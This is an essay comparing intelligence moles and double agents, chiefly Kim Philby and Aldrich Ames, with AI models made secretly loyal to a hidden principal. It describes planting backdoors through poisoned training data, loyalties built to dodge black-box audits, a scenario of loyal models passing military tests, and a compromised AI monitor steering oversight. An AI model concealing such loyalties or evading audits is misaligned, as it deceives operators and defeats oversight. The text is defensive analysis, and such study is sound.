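# Human Moles and Double Agents as an Analogy for AI Models with Secret Principals

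## What moles, double agents and secretly loyal AI models are

A mole is a member of an organisation who appears loyal to it while secretly serving an outside party. In espionage, the organisation is usually an intelligence service and the outside party a rival one, and professionals also use the term "penetration agent". Researchers in AI safety now worry about AI models with secret loyalties, meaning models that someone has deliberately trained to serve a particular person, company or state without the knowledge of the people who run and rely on them. Intelligence services have far longer experience of disloyal insiders than anyone has of disloyal models, and Graves and Pistillo et al. are among the writers who have applied that experience to AI.

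### Moles and double agents

"Mole" and "double agent" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. An invented case illustrates the difference. Anna is an analyst in Northland's intelligence service. Every few weeks she copies files for an officer of Southland's service, who tells her what to look for next. Anna is a mole because Northland pays and trusts her while she secretly works for Southland. The Southland officer is her handler, the person who directs a secret agent and receives what the agent supplies. Southland is her principal, the party whose interests she actually serves.

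Boris is an exporter who has never been on the staff of either country's intelligence service. Southland recruits him to report on Northland's harbours. He immediately tells Northland's service, which instructs him to pretend to cooperate and writes his reports from then on. Boris is a double agent because he appears to work for Southland while Northland controls him.

A mole normally has a staff job in the service she betrays, whereas a double agent is an outside agent to both services. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the CIA follow its own rules on double agents?* defines a double agent as someone who spies for two services but is ultimately loyal to one, without the other knowing. Whether someone is a double agent depends on what he holds back and on whose instructions. Some double agents don't know that they are doubles, because one service manipulates them into keeping something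 important from the other. A mole can also become a double agent, as Anna would if Northland caught her and offered her a lighter sentence for sending Southland false files.

One operation can use both a penetration agent and a double agent. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had a penetration agent inside the CIA, Aldrich Ames. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) recounts that the KGB also sent the Americans a double agent, Aleksandr Zhomov, as part of a disinformation campaign to protect Ames's identity. Zhomov was a "dangle", someone a service puts in its rival's way in the hope that the rival will recruit him. Double agents take a lot of work to run, since somebody has to keep supplying the other side with reports it will believe. *Observations on the Double Agent*, a declassified CIA essay by Begoum, warned that running even one was time-consuming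 and fit only for a competent and sophisticated service.

A secretly loyal AI model is in Anna's position. It works inside the organisation it betrays, with whatever access that organisation has given it.

### Three defences against a mole

Intelligence services defend themselves against moles mainly by vetting, compartmentalization and watching for behavioural indicators. These methods are based on different theories of how betrayal happens, and they fail in different ways.

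Vetting means checking a person's background and reliability before they get access to secrets and at intervals afterwards. Investigators look at finances, foreign contacts, criminal records and past employers, and some services add a polygraph, a machine that records bodily signs such as pulse and sweating during questioning. The theory is that something in the past of a future traitor, or of someone already working for the other side, will show up in records, in interviews or under stress. Vetting therefore does little to catch a recruit with a clean past who changes sides ten years later, or someone committed to the other side's cause who has been careful from the start.

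Compartmentalization limits the damage a mole can do, on the assumption that some mole will get in. Under the "need to know" rule, each person sees only the secrets their job requires, so a mole can betray only those. The rule also helps investigators after a leak, because if twelve people knew the secret, there are twelve suspects. The drawback is that colleagues who might have put two facts together never see both. The rule does little to restrict a mole among the officers who hunt for moles, because they have to look across compartments to do their work.

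A behavioural indicator is an observable sign that an intelligence service takes as a reason to look closer, such as unexplained money, documents copied for no evident purpose, a breach of security rules or an unreported trip abroad. The theory is that secretly serving someone else requires actions that leave traces. To know which traces to expect, counterintelligence officers ask why people betray, and the usual answer is a list of four motives with the acronym MICE: money, ideology, coercion and ego. Some of these motives leave much more evidence than others. Money shows up in bank accounts and in purchases such as cars. Coercion implies blackmail material, which an investigator may also find. Wounded pride may show as grievance at work, though many aggrieved employees never betray anyone. A mole who acts from ideology can live exactly like his honest colleagues.

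The list may also leave out the desire for a handler's trust and gratitude, which fits none of the four headings very well. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* concludes that agents want these more than a bargain over money. It draws on long interviews with "M.", a former double agent who worked against East Germany from the 1960s to the 1990s, first for the Dutch security service and from 1981 for the CIA. This is weak evidence on its own, because it is one man's account and the Dutch service refused to give the researchers its files on the operation.

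A harder problem for indicators is the base rate, which here means how common moles are among the people being screened. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service employs 20,000 people, of whom 5 are moles, and that its indicators flag 4 of the moles and only 3 per cent of everyone else. The service then has about 604 people to investigate, and about 600 of them are innocent. A sign that sounds damning in hindsight, such as an unexplained new car, was one of hundreds at the time, and someone had to decide which to pursue.

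### Weights, backdoors and audits

A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone who has them can copy the model exactly. Developers set the weights by training. They repeatedly run the model on enormous amounts of text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the weights slightly to improve its predictions. They then train it on smaller sets of examples, a step called fine-tuning, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Programmers don't write the model's behaviour down as rules, so there is no line of code such as "favour this company" for an inspector to find.

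This lets an attacker who can slip examples into the training data give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a word, a date or a situation. Joe Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, gives the example of a model that writes vulnerable code whenever the prompt mentions the year 2026 and behaves normally otherwise. Kwon cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. The absolute number of documents mattered, rather than their share of the data.

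Auditors can look for a secret loyalty with two levels of access. In a black-box audit, they can only send the model prompts and read its answers. They can ask the model whether it favours anyone and compare it with other models, but if no prompt contains the trigger, the model behaves normally. Guessing an arbitrary trigger is impractical. A random password of ten lower-case letters has about 141 trillion possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need about four and a half years to try them all.

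In a white-box audit, the auditors can also inspect the weights and the model's internal activity while it works. Neural Cleanse, a method that Kwon describes, uses this access to search for backdoors in models that sort inputs into categories. For each category, it looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the model choose that category. An unusually small change suggests that somebody has planted a backdoor. The auditor doesn't have to know the trigger in advance. But auditors can inspect a model's weights and activity and still understand little of what they see, and a method like this finds only backdoors that leave the kind of mark it measures.

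### What counts as a secret loyalty

The definition now in common use comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. A model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, a condition the paper's abstract leaves unstated. Without it, a model that drifted into favouring its maker would also count.

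Secrecy matters just as much. If a company discloses that its assistant recommends the company's own products, customers can complain or go elsewhere, and a regulator can read the policy. Kwon and colleagues argue that such pressures may deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones need technical defences because they are designed to escape that scrutiny.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two axes. Activation breadth is the range of situations that activate the loyalty, from a single trigger chosen by the attacker to any conversation in which the model sees an opportunity, with the model assessing every one. Action breadth is how freely the model then chooses what to do, from performing one fixed act to doing whatever it judges would help the principal most.

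When both are narrow, the loyalty is little more than a backdoor that benefits someone. Lamerton and Roger built something close to this for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Their model behaves as an ordinary assistant unless a user shows extreme views that would benefit one politician if acted on. In that case, it encourages the user to act.

A secret loyalty can also have a narrow trigger but leave the model to decide how to act on it. Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, imagines an attacker who serves Kim Jong Un and wants a model that is helpful and harmless in 99 per cent of its conversations, but subtly nudges users towards Pyongyang's view in those about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. No one could script those nudges beforehand, so the model would have to choose them itself.

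Broad activation with a fixed action seems to be the least discussed combination. In a hypothetical example, an office assistant judges whether each document it handles could embarrass a certain minister and, if so, always leaves the minister's name out of the summary.

When both are broad, the model most closely resembles a human mole. According to Kwon, it would need to represent who its principal is and what the principal wants, judge whether the present situation offers an opening, estimate the risk of detection, and choose an action. It might do nothing for months. Methods like Neural Cleanse have little to detect here, since no fixed trigger leads to a fixed output. However, Kwon expects that instilling a general goal takes considerably more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, which would give data filters more chances to catch it, though he is uncertain how large the difference is.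 Researchers have shown that narrow versions work, but it is not yet known whether present methods can produce the broad ones, which Banerjee fears most.

### Who might plant one

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss this question in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They name government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries as possible culprits, but think the most likely is an executive at a leading AI company. In their scenario, a chief executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that openly obey him. He orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to its successor. Eventually the army buys military systems from the company. It tests them carefully, but by then the loyalty is several generations old, and the loyal models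 can put great effort into passing the tests.

With secretly loyal AI models, a coup would no longer need many human accomplices, and not every system would have to be loyal. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that 10 per cent might be enough if the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say the scenario depends on AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025. They thought it would be very difficult then to slip a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because doing so took so much technical work by so many people. They accept that detection will improve, but worry that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or no access to the model's internals and training data. A year later, Kwon and colleagues could point to small-scale loyalties in openly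 available models that black-box audits had missed. This shows that a concealed loyalty can be built, but not that one could get past the staff of a large company.

Banerjee counts foreign states, along with the executives, as possible secret principals because several of these states are expected to have insiders in the leading AI companies by the time AI does most AI research. In that case, a human mole would make the AI model secretly loyal to a foreign state.

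### Planted loyalties and goals nobody intended

AI safety researchers have long worried about a different kind of hidden goal, usually called misalignment, that arises in training without anyone intending it. A misaligned model and a secretly loyal one may behave equally well in tests. But someone deliberately gave the loyal model its goal and someone benefits from it, so defenders have leads to investigate.

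Someone who plants a secret loyalty has to reach the model through its data, code or weights, and may leave traces in logs and records. The threat of punishment can deter them. The search is also narrower because a secret loyalty has a beneficiary, and an auditor can list the people and states it might plausibly serve more easily than every goal a model might have acquired by accident. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 counting every company insider with access to the training systems. Banerjee also expects loyalties to differ between companies, so one company's model could be used to check another's.

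Banerjee concludes from this that secret loyalties are "strictly easier" to defend against than misalignment. "Strictly" seems too strong. An attacker can find out which tests the auditors run and keep adjusting the model until it passes them, while no one has a reason to do this for misalignment that arises by accident in training. The cross-check between companies also fails if one company gets far ahead of the rest, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

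A model could become loyal to its maker by accident, for example because favouring the company scored well in training. Under Forethought's definition, this isn't a secret loyalty because nobody intended it, but an auditor who examined only the model might be unable to tell whether the loyalty was deliberate. If such accidents turn out to be common, someone who made a model secretly loyal on purpose could plausibly claim it was an accident.

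Someone tries to hide a planted loyalty in a person or a model from the defenders. So for both, it is useful to ask what the defenders checked, what they missed, and what eventually exposed the loyalty.

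## Kim Philby: a Soviet agent in charge of finding Soviet agents

Harold "Kim" Philby was a mole in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, which he joined in 1940 and left in 1951. For part of that time he ran its section for countering Soviet espionage. A separate service, MI5, was responsible for catching Soviet agents inside Britain. Philby, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross were the Cambridge Five, Cambridge University graduates whom Soviet intelligence recruited in the 1930s.

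In January 2025 the UK National Archives opened more than 100 MI5 files, which Dunton describes in *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*. Twenty-one of them concern Philby, including transcripts of his interrogations and the confession he wrote in 1963. Lomas (2025) cautions in *The beginning of the end for the Cambridge Five* that such files mostly add detail to a story whose outline was already public. But the new files help with a few points that historians previously had to infer, such as who betrayed a Soviet defector in 1945.

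### Recruitment, and vetting by acquaintance

Philby left Cambridge in 1933 and went to Vienna, where he married Litzi Friedmann, an Austrian active in the communist underground. After the couple moved to London, he met Arnold Deutsch, a Soviet intelligence officer, in Regent's Park in June 1934, according to Times Online's *How MI5 spent 18 years hunting the spy it had already caught* (2009). *Spies and Gentlemen*, the Dublin Review of Books' review of Ben Macintyre's book on Philby, describes Deutsch as looking for radical students at the best universities who might hold influential posts many years later. Deutsch advised Philby to become a journalist and to appear right-wing. Philby reported on the Spanish Civil War for *The Times* while sending Moscow details of troops and weapons. He then spent years trying to get into British intelligence, Moscow's top target.

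MI6 accepted him in 1940 after very little checking. The standard procedure at the time was "negative vetting", which The Cipher Brief's *A Cold War Spy Dossier Revealed* explains. MI5 looked up the candidate's name in its records and, if it found nothing adverse, told the employer that it had no objection. Nobody made further inquiries. This search could only find people who had already come to MI5's attention, typically through the Communist Party, so a communist who kept away from the party would pass, and Deutsch counted on this.

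However, Philby had a communist wife and had belonged to the Cambridge University Socialist Society. He got past this because Valentine Vivian, a senior MI6 officer, vouched for him. Vivian had been a colleague of Philby's father in India and accepted the father's assurance that his son's communism had been youthful silliness.

MI6 needed to know where Philby's loyalty lay. Vivian had no way of knowing that, so he judged Philby by his family, whom he did know. On Philby's politics he relied on the father, who had every reason to be kind and may have known only what his son had told him. The damaging fact did come up, but the father, whom Vivian trusted, gave an innocent explanation, and Vivian no longer saw a reason to look further. After that, colleagues could assume that somebody had checked Philby.

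Vetting by acquaintance mostly shows whether a candidate belongs to the same social world as the people vetting them. Deutsch deliberately recruited from that world, and the Soviets had wanted Philby because of the same background that reassured MI6.

Better information might not have kept him out. In 1955 Harold Macmillan, then foreign secretary, had to explain to the House of Commons how Maclean had entered the diplomatic service. He asked whether MPs would have barred a man in the 1930s for having had communist sympathies as a student, and Hansard (1955), the official record of debates, shows members answering "No". Many Cambridge students of the time saw communism as the best way to oppose fascism, and very few of them became spies, so student communism was a weak indicator of espionage. The government introduced "positive vetting", in which investigators actively look into a candidate's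 background, only after the Cambridge spies were exposed.

### The Volkov affair

Once inside, Philby easily got secrets unrelated to his job. The BBC's *Kim Philby, British double agent, reveals all in secret video* describes a recording of a 1981 lecture in which he told East German intelligence officers how he did it. He took the archivist out for a drink two or three times a week, and the archivist let him have files that compartmentalization should have kept from him. Every evening he left with a full briefcase, gave the documents to his Soviet contact to photograph, and put them back early the next morning.

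Late in the war, MI6 was building up Section IX, its new unit for countering Soviet espionage. Philby's handler told him to become its head by removing his superior, Felix Cowgill. Philby did so through office intrigue, though he said he rather liked Cowgill. Coldspur's *Kim Philby's German Moonshine*, by an independent researcher, dates Philby's appointment as head to October 1944.

Within a year, the post saved Philby from exposure. Hale reconstructs the case in *Espionage, Double-Dealing and Mystery*. On 27 August 1945 Konstantin Volkov, officially the Soviet vice-consul in Istanbul, wrote to his British counterpart asking for a meeting. The British vice-consul lost the letter and forgot about it. On 4 September Volkov came in person with his wife and explained that he was really the deputy chief of Soviet intelligence in Turkey and wanted to defect. Nine days later he returned and offered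 to name 314 Soviet agents in Turkey and 250 in Britain in exchange for £50,000 and asylum. Those in Britain included two Foreign Office diplomats and a man acting as head of a section of British counter-espionage in London.

John Reed, the diplomat who interpreted for Volkov, remembered the offer differently in a 1988 interview reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Konstantin Volkov*. He recalled a price of £27,500 and three agents in Britain, but he too remembered that one of them was the head of a counter-espionage organisation in London.

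Volkov warned that Soviet intelligence was reading British coded telegrams, so the consulate sent its report to London by diplomatic bag, which took days. Sir Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, gave it to Philby. Hale dates this to 9 September, which must be a slip, since Volkov didn't set out his terms until about the 13th. Philby urgently met his Soviet controller, Boris Krotov, and persuaded Menzies to send him to Istanbul to interview Volkov. He arrived on 26 September at the earliest. He twice had the consulate telephone the Russians and ask for Volkov. Accounts differ on whether Volkov was still in the city when Philby landed, but the British never reached him. Soviet officers sedated Volkov and his wife and carried them on stretchers to an aircraft bound for Moscow, where they were tortured and executed.

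Philby told Menzies that Volkov must have changed his mind. The British had another explanation that did not involve a mole, because someone at the consulate had mentioned Volkov's name on a telephone line that the Soviets tapped. Philby wrote in his memoirs that the theory of a tip-off to the Russians had no solid evidence behind it and "was not worth including in my report". In 2020, Hale called this almost certainly a lie. According to Dunton, the files opened in 2025 record that Philby admitted in 1963 to passing information about Volkov to the Russians.

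The affair shows how a mole who runs the search for moles can steer it. The accusation against Philby reached his own desk, which gave him time to warn Moscow before anyone in London could act on it. His job gave him a legitimate reason to take over the case, so he could choose how quickly to travel and whom to approach. When the witness disappeared, Philby had to report why, and he left out the one explanation that pointed to himself without having to forge anything. An honest officer with bad luck could have caused the same delays and written the same report, so nothing in the record looked like sabotage.

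Philby also benefited because no one else was working on the case in parallel. The British ambassador disliked spies and kept the MI6 station chief in Istanbul out of the matter until Philby arrived. Hale thinks the station chief would almost certainly have moved the Volkovs to safety. If Menzies had given a copy of the report to someone outside Philby's section, Philby would have had to explain himself to a person who had read the same description of the traitor. Using an AI model to monitor other models carries a similar risk, since the monitor may have a secret principal too.

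### Washington, and the flight of Burgess and Maclean

Philby headed the MI6 station in Istanbul from 1947, and in September 1949 he became MI6's chief in Washington, where he dealt with the CIA and the FBI. He betrayed an operation to send guerrillas into communist Albania, and Albanian forces caught and killed nearly all of them. He regularly had long lunches with James Angleton, a rising CIA officer whom he had helped to train in London during the war.

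Philby's posting to Washington let him follow another hunt for a Soviet agent. In January 1949 the British had learned that some of their secrets had reached Moscow a few years earlier. American codebreakers working on Soviet messages in the Venona project found that the source was an agent codenamed Homer. Investigators took two years to narrow the field to Maclean, whom Philby had already identified as Homer.

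Burgess, meanwhile, was working at the Washington embassy and living in Philby's house. When Burgess returned to London in 1951, Philby had him warn Maclean. He made Burgess promise not to flee too, because Burgess was known to be Philby's friend. MI5 was watching Maclean in London but not at his home in the country, because it feared he would notice the surveillance there. In May 1951 Maclean fled, and Burgess broke his promise and went with him.

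### Why strong suspicion did not become proof

MI6 recalled Philby to London, where Dick White, the head of counter-intelligence at MI5, interviewed him. To save himself, Philby offered White information suggesting that his two friends were Soviet spies. The head of the CIA told MI6 to dismiss Philby or lose the Americans' cooperation, and Philby resigned under pressure in July 1951. On 12 December the barrister Helenus "Buster" Milmo interrogated him for MI5. The transcript is 89 pages long, and by Dunton's account Philby often had no answer.

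MI5's case against Philby consisted mostly of associations. He had known Burgess since Cambridge, given him a room, had communist friends, and known about the inquiry into Maclean. All of this could also have been true of an innocent man. Volkov, who might have been able to say whether Philby was a spy, was dead. According to Coldspur's *Kim Philby in 1951*, both interrogations concentrated on how Maclean had received his final warning and neglected possible earlier leaks. Philby could explain the warning by suggesting that Burgess had overheard something.

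Only a confession could still lead to a conviction. Decoded Soviet messages made poor evidence in court because a defence lawyer could attack them as unreliable, and MI5 had caught no one handing over documents. Philby understood this and admitted nothing, using his stammer to break up Milmo's rapid questions. In 1981 he advised the East Germans to tell all their agents never to confess.

In the same lecture Philby gave two reasons for his long survival: the British class system, in which people could not accept that one of their own was a traitor, and the number of people in MI6 who had a lot to lose if he turned out to be one. The first reason would have pleased his audience of communist intelligence officers, but other accounts support both. MI5 thought him guilty, while his MI6 colleagues refused to believe it, above all his close friend Nicholas Elliott. The CIA was split, with Angleton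 on Philby's side. MI6 eventually demanded that MI5 either produce evidence or clear him, then got permission to conduct the next interview itself and sent him home with a handshake.

In October 1955 the MP Marcus Lipton accused the government of covering up Philby's activities as the "third man" who had warned Burgess and Maclean. Macmillan replied on 7 November that he had "no reason to conclude" that Philby had ever betrayed his country. Nobody had found proof, and Macmillan made the serious argument that punishing employees on suspicion soon turns into personal vendettas or tyranny. But his statement went further than saying the case was unproven, and it made Philby respectable again. By 1956 Philby was in Beirut as a correspondent for *The Observer* and *The Economist*, and working for MI6 once more.

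Flora Solomon, an old acquaintance, finally exposed Philby in the early 1960s when she told the British that he had tried to recruit her as a Soviet agent before he joined MI6. She had known this for decades and came forward because his articles about Israel disgusted her. In January 1963 Elliott flew to Beirut and offered his friend immunity in return for the truth. On 11 January Philby handed over a partial confession, claiming he had stopped spying in 1946. On 23 January he escaped to the Soviet Union. Macintyre believes that MI6 let him go because a trial would have been too embarrassing.

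In July 1963 Edward Heath, then a government minister, told the Commons that Philby had warned Maclean and that no one could have discovered the evidence in 1955 (Hansard, 1963). MI5 may well have done all it could, but Solomon already had the evidence and could have given it at any time. Heath also said that Philby had had no access to official information since 1951, which is hard to reconcile with his work for MI6 in Beirut. Two weeks later the Commons formally recorded that events had justified Lipton's allegation.

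### James Angleton and the damage done by false suspicion

Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974 and made the opposite mistake. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected to the CIA in Finland in December 1961. Under his influence, Angleton came to believe that the KGB had penetrated the CIA at a high level and was using its moles there to plant false agents on the Americans. *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011), published in the CIA's own journal, traces the effects of this theory, which CIA officers called the "Monster Plot".

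The theory left almost no room for evidence against it. Under it, a new defector who supported Golitsyn confirmed the plot, and one who contradicted him must have been sent by the KGB. Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, came under this suspicion after defecting in 1964. According to Providence's *Espionage Conspiracies Divine Sovereignty* (2018), the CIA imprisoned him for several years at Angleton's urging to make him confess, and later apologised and gave him a pension. Angleton also accepted Golitsyn's claim that the split between the Soviet Union and China was staged to deceive the West.

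Historians disagree about how far Philby was responsible for Angleton's fear of Soviet agents. The Cipher Brief's article blames Philby's betrayal directly, saying Angleton never really recovered from it. A Bangor Daily News review of *Cold Warrior*, Tom Mangold's biography of Angleton, emphasizes Golitsyn. Thomas Powers's "The Monster Plot," in the London Review of Books, traces the fear to Angleton's habit of studying how the items in a chronology connected, as one might study the words of a poem, until a hidden design appeared. The dates don't settle the question, because Golitsyn's defection and the proof of Philby's guilt came within about a year of each other. Philby's case did give Angleton one sound reason for his fear, since it showed that a service could unknowingly put a Soviet agent in charge of its anti-Soviet work.

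Angleton pressed for a joint mole hunt by the CIA and the FBI. Over the years, CIA colleagues or KGB defectors named two former chiefs of the CIA's Soviet division, three other senior CIA executives, the former CIA director William Colby and Angleton himself as possible moles. The hunt ruined careers, although The Stacks Reader's *The Shadow of the Mole*, which lists these suspects, notes that nobody had proved any of the allegations.

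It also damaged the CIA's main work, which was learning about the Soviet Union. Angleton claimed to have turned away at least 22 Soviets as double agents. Mangold reports that the CIA and the FBI later established that all of them were genuine. An internal CIA study found that the reasoning behind the Monster Plot had made it harder to recruit new sources, cast doubt on existing ones, and led officers to distrust information they could have confirmed. The study didn't measure the full loss, because searching all the case files would have taken too long. A real mole in Angleton's job would have wanted much the same results. Colby dismissed Angleton in 1974.

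Britain also had a mole hunt. MI5 had identified all five Cambridge spies by the early 1950s, but didn't realize it, because information from a later defector seemed to rule out Cairncross as the fifth. Peter Wright, an MI5 officer, became convinced that more Soviet agents were hiding in the service, and accused even Sir Roger Hollis, its former head, who was innocent. The search ended the careers of other innocent people, and at least one suspect killed himself. In the early 1980s Oleg Gordievsky, an MI6 agent inside the KGB, confirmed that the fifth man was Cairncross, whom MI5 had first interviewed in 1951. The FBI later pursued the wrong man for years while looking for Robert Hanssen.

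## Aldrich Ames: unexplained money and two passed polygraph tests

Aldrich Ames was a mole in the CIA who sold secrets to the KGB, and later to its Russian successor, from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in 1994. The CIA had checked him far more thoroughly than MI6 checked Philby. It investigated his background and gave him a polygraph test when he joined in 1962, and he passed two more tests while he was spying. His colleagues could see that he drank heavily, broke security rules and spent several times his salary. The CIA Inspector General and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence both tried to explain why he lasted almost nine years. The committee's report, *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), relied heavily on the Inspector General's findings.

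### From the embassy to the arrest

In September 1983 the CIA made Ames head of counterintelligence for its Soviet operations, which gave him access to every CIA case involving a Soviet intelligence officer. From 1984 he also met Soviet embassy officials in Washington, with CIA and FBI approval, to judge whether they might become sources. He was in debt after a divorce.

On 16 April 1985 he walked into the embassy and left an envelope for its senior KGB officer. The letter inside described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA, and asked for $50,000. Ames believed the KGB already controlled these men as double agents, so he thought he was selling it almost nothing of value. To prove who he was, he enclosed a page of a CIA staff directory with his name highlighted. He had the money by 17 May.

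Ames later said he had meant to stop there. But on 13 June he carried between five and seven pounds of documents out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags and gave them to Sergey Chuvakhin, the Soviet diplomat who acted as his go-between. The documents identified more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most valuable Soviet sources. Ames admitted that he did this partly to protect himself, since a source inside the KGB was most likely to tell the CIA about him. Philby had betrayed Volkov for the same reason.

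The KGB arrested one source after another, and the CIA's Soviet operations virtually collapsed. In 1988 the CIA counted 16 recruited agents lost in 1985 and 1986, while a later investigation found as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations that had failed or ended suspiciously. The Soviets executed at least ten sources. Ames later admitted giving away information on more than a hundred cases, though Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent spying at the same time, had betrayed some of the same people.

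The KGB usually paid Ames between $20,000 and $50,000 per meeting. By May 1989 it had given him about $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000 in Moscow. The Senate committee put the total he received at roughly $2.5 million.

He worked in Rome from July 1986 to July 1989 and returned to headquarters, where he held several more sensitive posts. The FBI opened a full investigation of him in 1993 and arrested him on 21 February 1994 because he was about to fly to a conference in Moscow. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence. His wife Rosario, who had known about the spying since at least 1992, received 63 months.

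### What his colleagues saw

Between April 1985 and November 1993, Ames spent at least $1.4 million while taking home about $336,000 in pay. In Rome, one officer thought his spending "blatantly excessive", and the security officer there raised it with the senior CIA officer. Nothing about it went into Ames's file, because everyone believed that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family. Ames encouraged this belief, but he wasn't its only source. When the CIA investigated Rosario before the marriage, some of her friends described the family as wealthy, and nobody checked in Colombia.

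In August 1989 the couple paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Virginia. They told their title insurance agent that the money was an inheritance from Rosario's family. Ames told friends that her uncle had bought them the house to celebrate the birth of their son. He also had a notarized letter prepared describing the money as a gift from his mother-in-law. Nobody compared these accounts or asked to see the letter.

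His drinking was even better known. CIA security officers had recorded drunken incidents at Christmas parties in 1973 and 1974, but his supervisors apparently never heard of them. A supervisor in Mexico City, where he worked in the early 1980s, asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse. Ames had one counselling session, and his next managers didn't know about the problem. One supervisor in Rome remembered him being drunk about three times a week. In 1987 he passed out in the street there after an embassy reception and woke up in hospital.

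Managers later explained that heavy drinking was common in the Directorate of Operations, which ran the CIA's secret agents, and that other officers were worse. This was a fair reason not to suspect Ames of spying, though a poor one for leaving him in charge of secrets. The CIA Inspector General concluded that alcohol abuse does not predict espionage, because spies are so rare and drinking problems so common.

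Ames also had to report his meetings with Soviet officials. He wrote up some of his early lunches with Chuvakhin, but stopped in July 1985. The FBI knew the lunches were continuing and asked the CIA two or three times for the missing reports. FBI officials assumed he was slow with paperwork, as he had been for years, but he later told the Inspector General that he was withholding the reports deliberately. Complete reports might have contained contradictions, or persuaded somebody to stop the lunches as a waste of time. The CIA office responsible for the operation didn't press him. Senior managers in his own division, who said they would have forbidden the meetings, didn't know about them. In Rome, a subordinate searched the office database and concluded that he was concealing contacts with a Soviet official there, but she told no senior manager.

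His carelessness with secrets went back to at least 1976, when he left a briefcase on a New York subway train. The papers inside could have exposed a Soviet source, and the FBI recovered the briefcase within hours from a Polish émigré. In 1980 he left top-secret communications equipment unsecured. In 1985 he took Rosario to the safe house where the CIA was questioning Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB defector. His superiors blamed all this on bad habits, and in 31 years he never received an official reprimand.

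These bad habits were genuine, and they protected him. When Ames stopped filing reports, it looked like his usual behavior, but the same change in a punctual officer might have raised questions.

Each office knew only part of this. The Office of Security knew about the party incidents, the Rome station knew about the spending, and the FBI's Washington office had records of the lunches. Managers rarely wrote anything down when Ames moved to a new post. The Senate committee also blamed a culture in which an officer who had passed his training, his polygraph and a foreign posting became a "member of the club" whose fitness nobody questioned again.

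The individual signs were also common. One investigator looking for a possible mole in another CIA office reviewed 90 employees and identified ten suspects. He reported that "there are so many problem personalities...that no one stands out". The CIA Inspector General thought Ames should have stood out nonetheless, because he combined poor work and sudden wealth with access to every compromised case. The access and the wealth seem to have distinguished him far more than the poor work, since the CIA had plenty of lazy officers but few who knew about all the lost agents and had become rich after the losses.

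### Why the CIA looked elsewhere

Connecting these facts required someone to be looking for a mole, and for several years hardly anyone was. The first explanation for the losses was another traitor, Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had dismissed in 1983. Howard had given the KGB details of several operations, and he fled the country in September 1985 after Yurchenko's information exposed him. But he could plausibly account for fewer than half of the losses, and by the end of 1985 the CIA's Soviet division knew that he had not known about several of the arrested agents.

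A senior official then reviewed the failed cases for the CIA's director and concluded that each had failed because of its own problems. Some of the agents may well have made mistakes, but by explaining the cases one at a time, he left out the most alarming fact, that so many had failed at once.

The CIA also suspected that the KGB was intercepting its communications, but its tests found nothing. In early 1987 investigators got another possible explanation from a report that Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard, had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow. They spent months on it before most of them dropped it that August. Ames wrote to the KGB from Rome that the Lonetree case would divert attention from him.

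The KGB created diversions of its own. It spread the word among its staff that Howard was to blame, and made at least one arrested agent contact an acquaintance in the United States as though he were free. In June 1988 a KGB officer told the CIA that five of the cases Ames had betrayed had failed because of poor technique by the agents or their American handlers. CIA analysts spent much of the next two years on this story.

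The speed of the arrests also misled counterintelligence officers, who believed a service with a mole would avoid arresting everyone he named, since that would reveal there was a mole. Ames's handlers agreed and told him they regretted the danger to him, but they believed Soviet political leaders had felt they had little choice.

Attitudes also held the CIA back. After the Howard case, a presidential advisory board criticized the Soviet division for being unable to "think the unthinkable", that one of its own officers could be a spy. The CIA Inspector General traced part of the weakness in counterintelligence to Angleton, whose excesses had damaged its standing, which never recovered. But he also thought that people used Angleton as an excuse to play down counterintelligence work.

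In October 1986 the CIA assigned only four people to the search, two of them already retired. Managers wanted a small team so that the mole wouldn't hear of the search, and they chose people who knew Soviet operations rather than trained investigators. The team drew up no formal list of suspects. When the CIA reorganized its counterintelligence work in 1988, the members took on other duties.

The FBI had set up its own team of six after losing two agents. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), the team found that as many as 250 employees in the Washington office alone had probably known about the two cases, but it didn't investigate any of them individually. The team reported in September 1987 that it had no evidence of a current mole in the FBI, without mentioning that it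 had done essentially nothing to look for one, and then disbanded.

### Matching the deposits to the meetings

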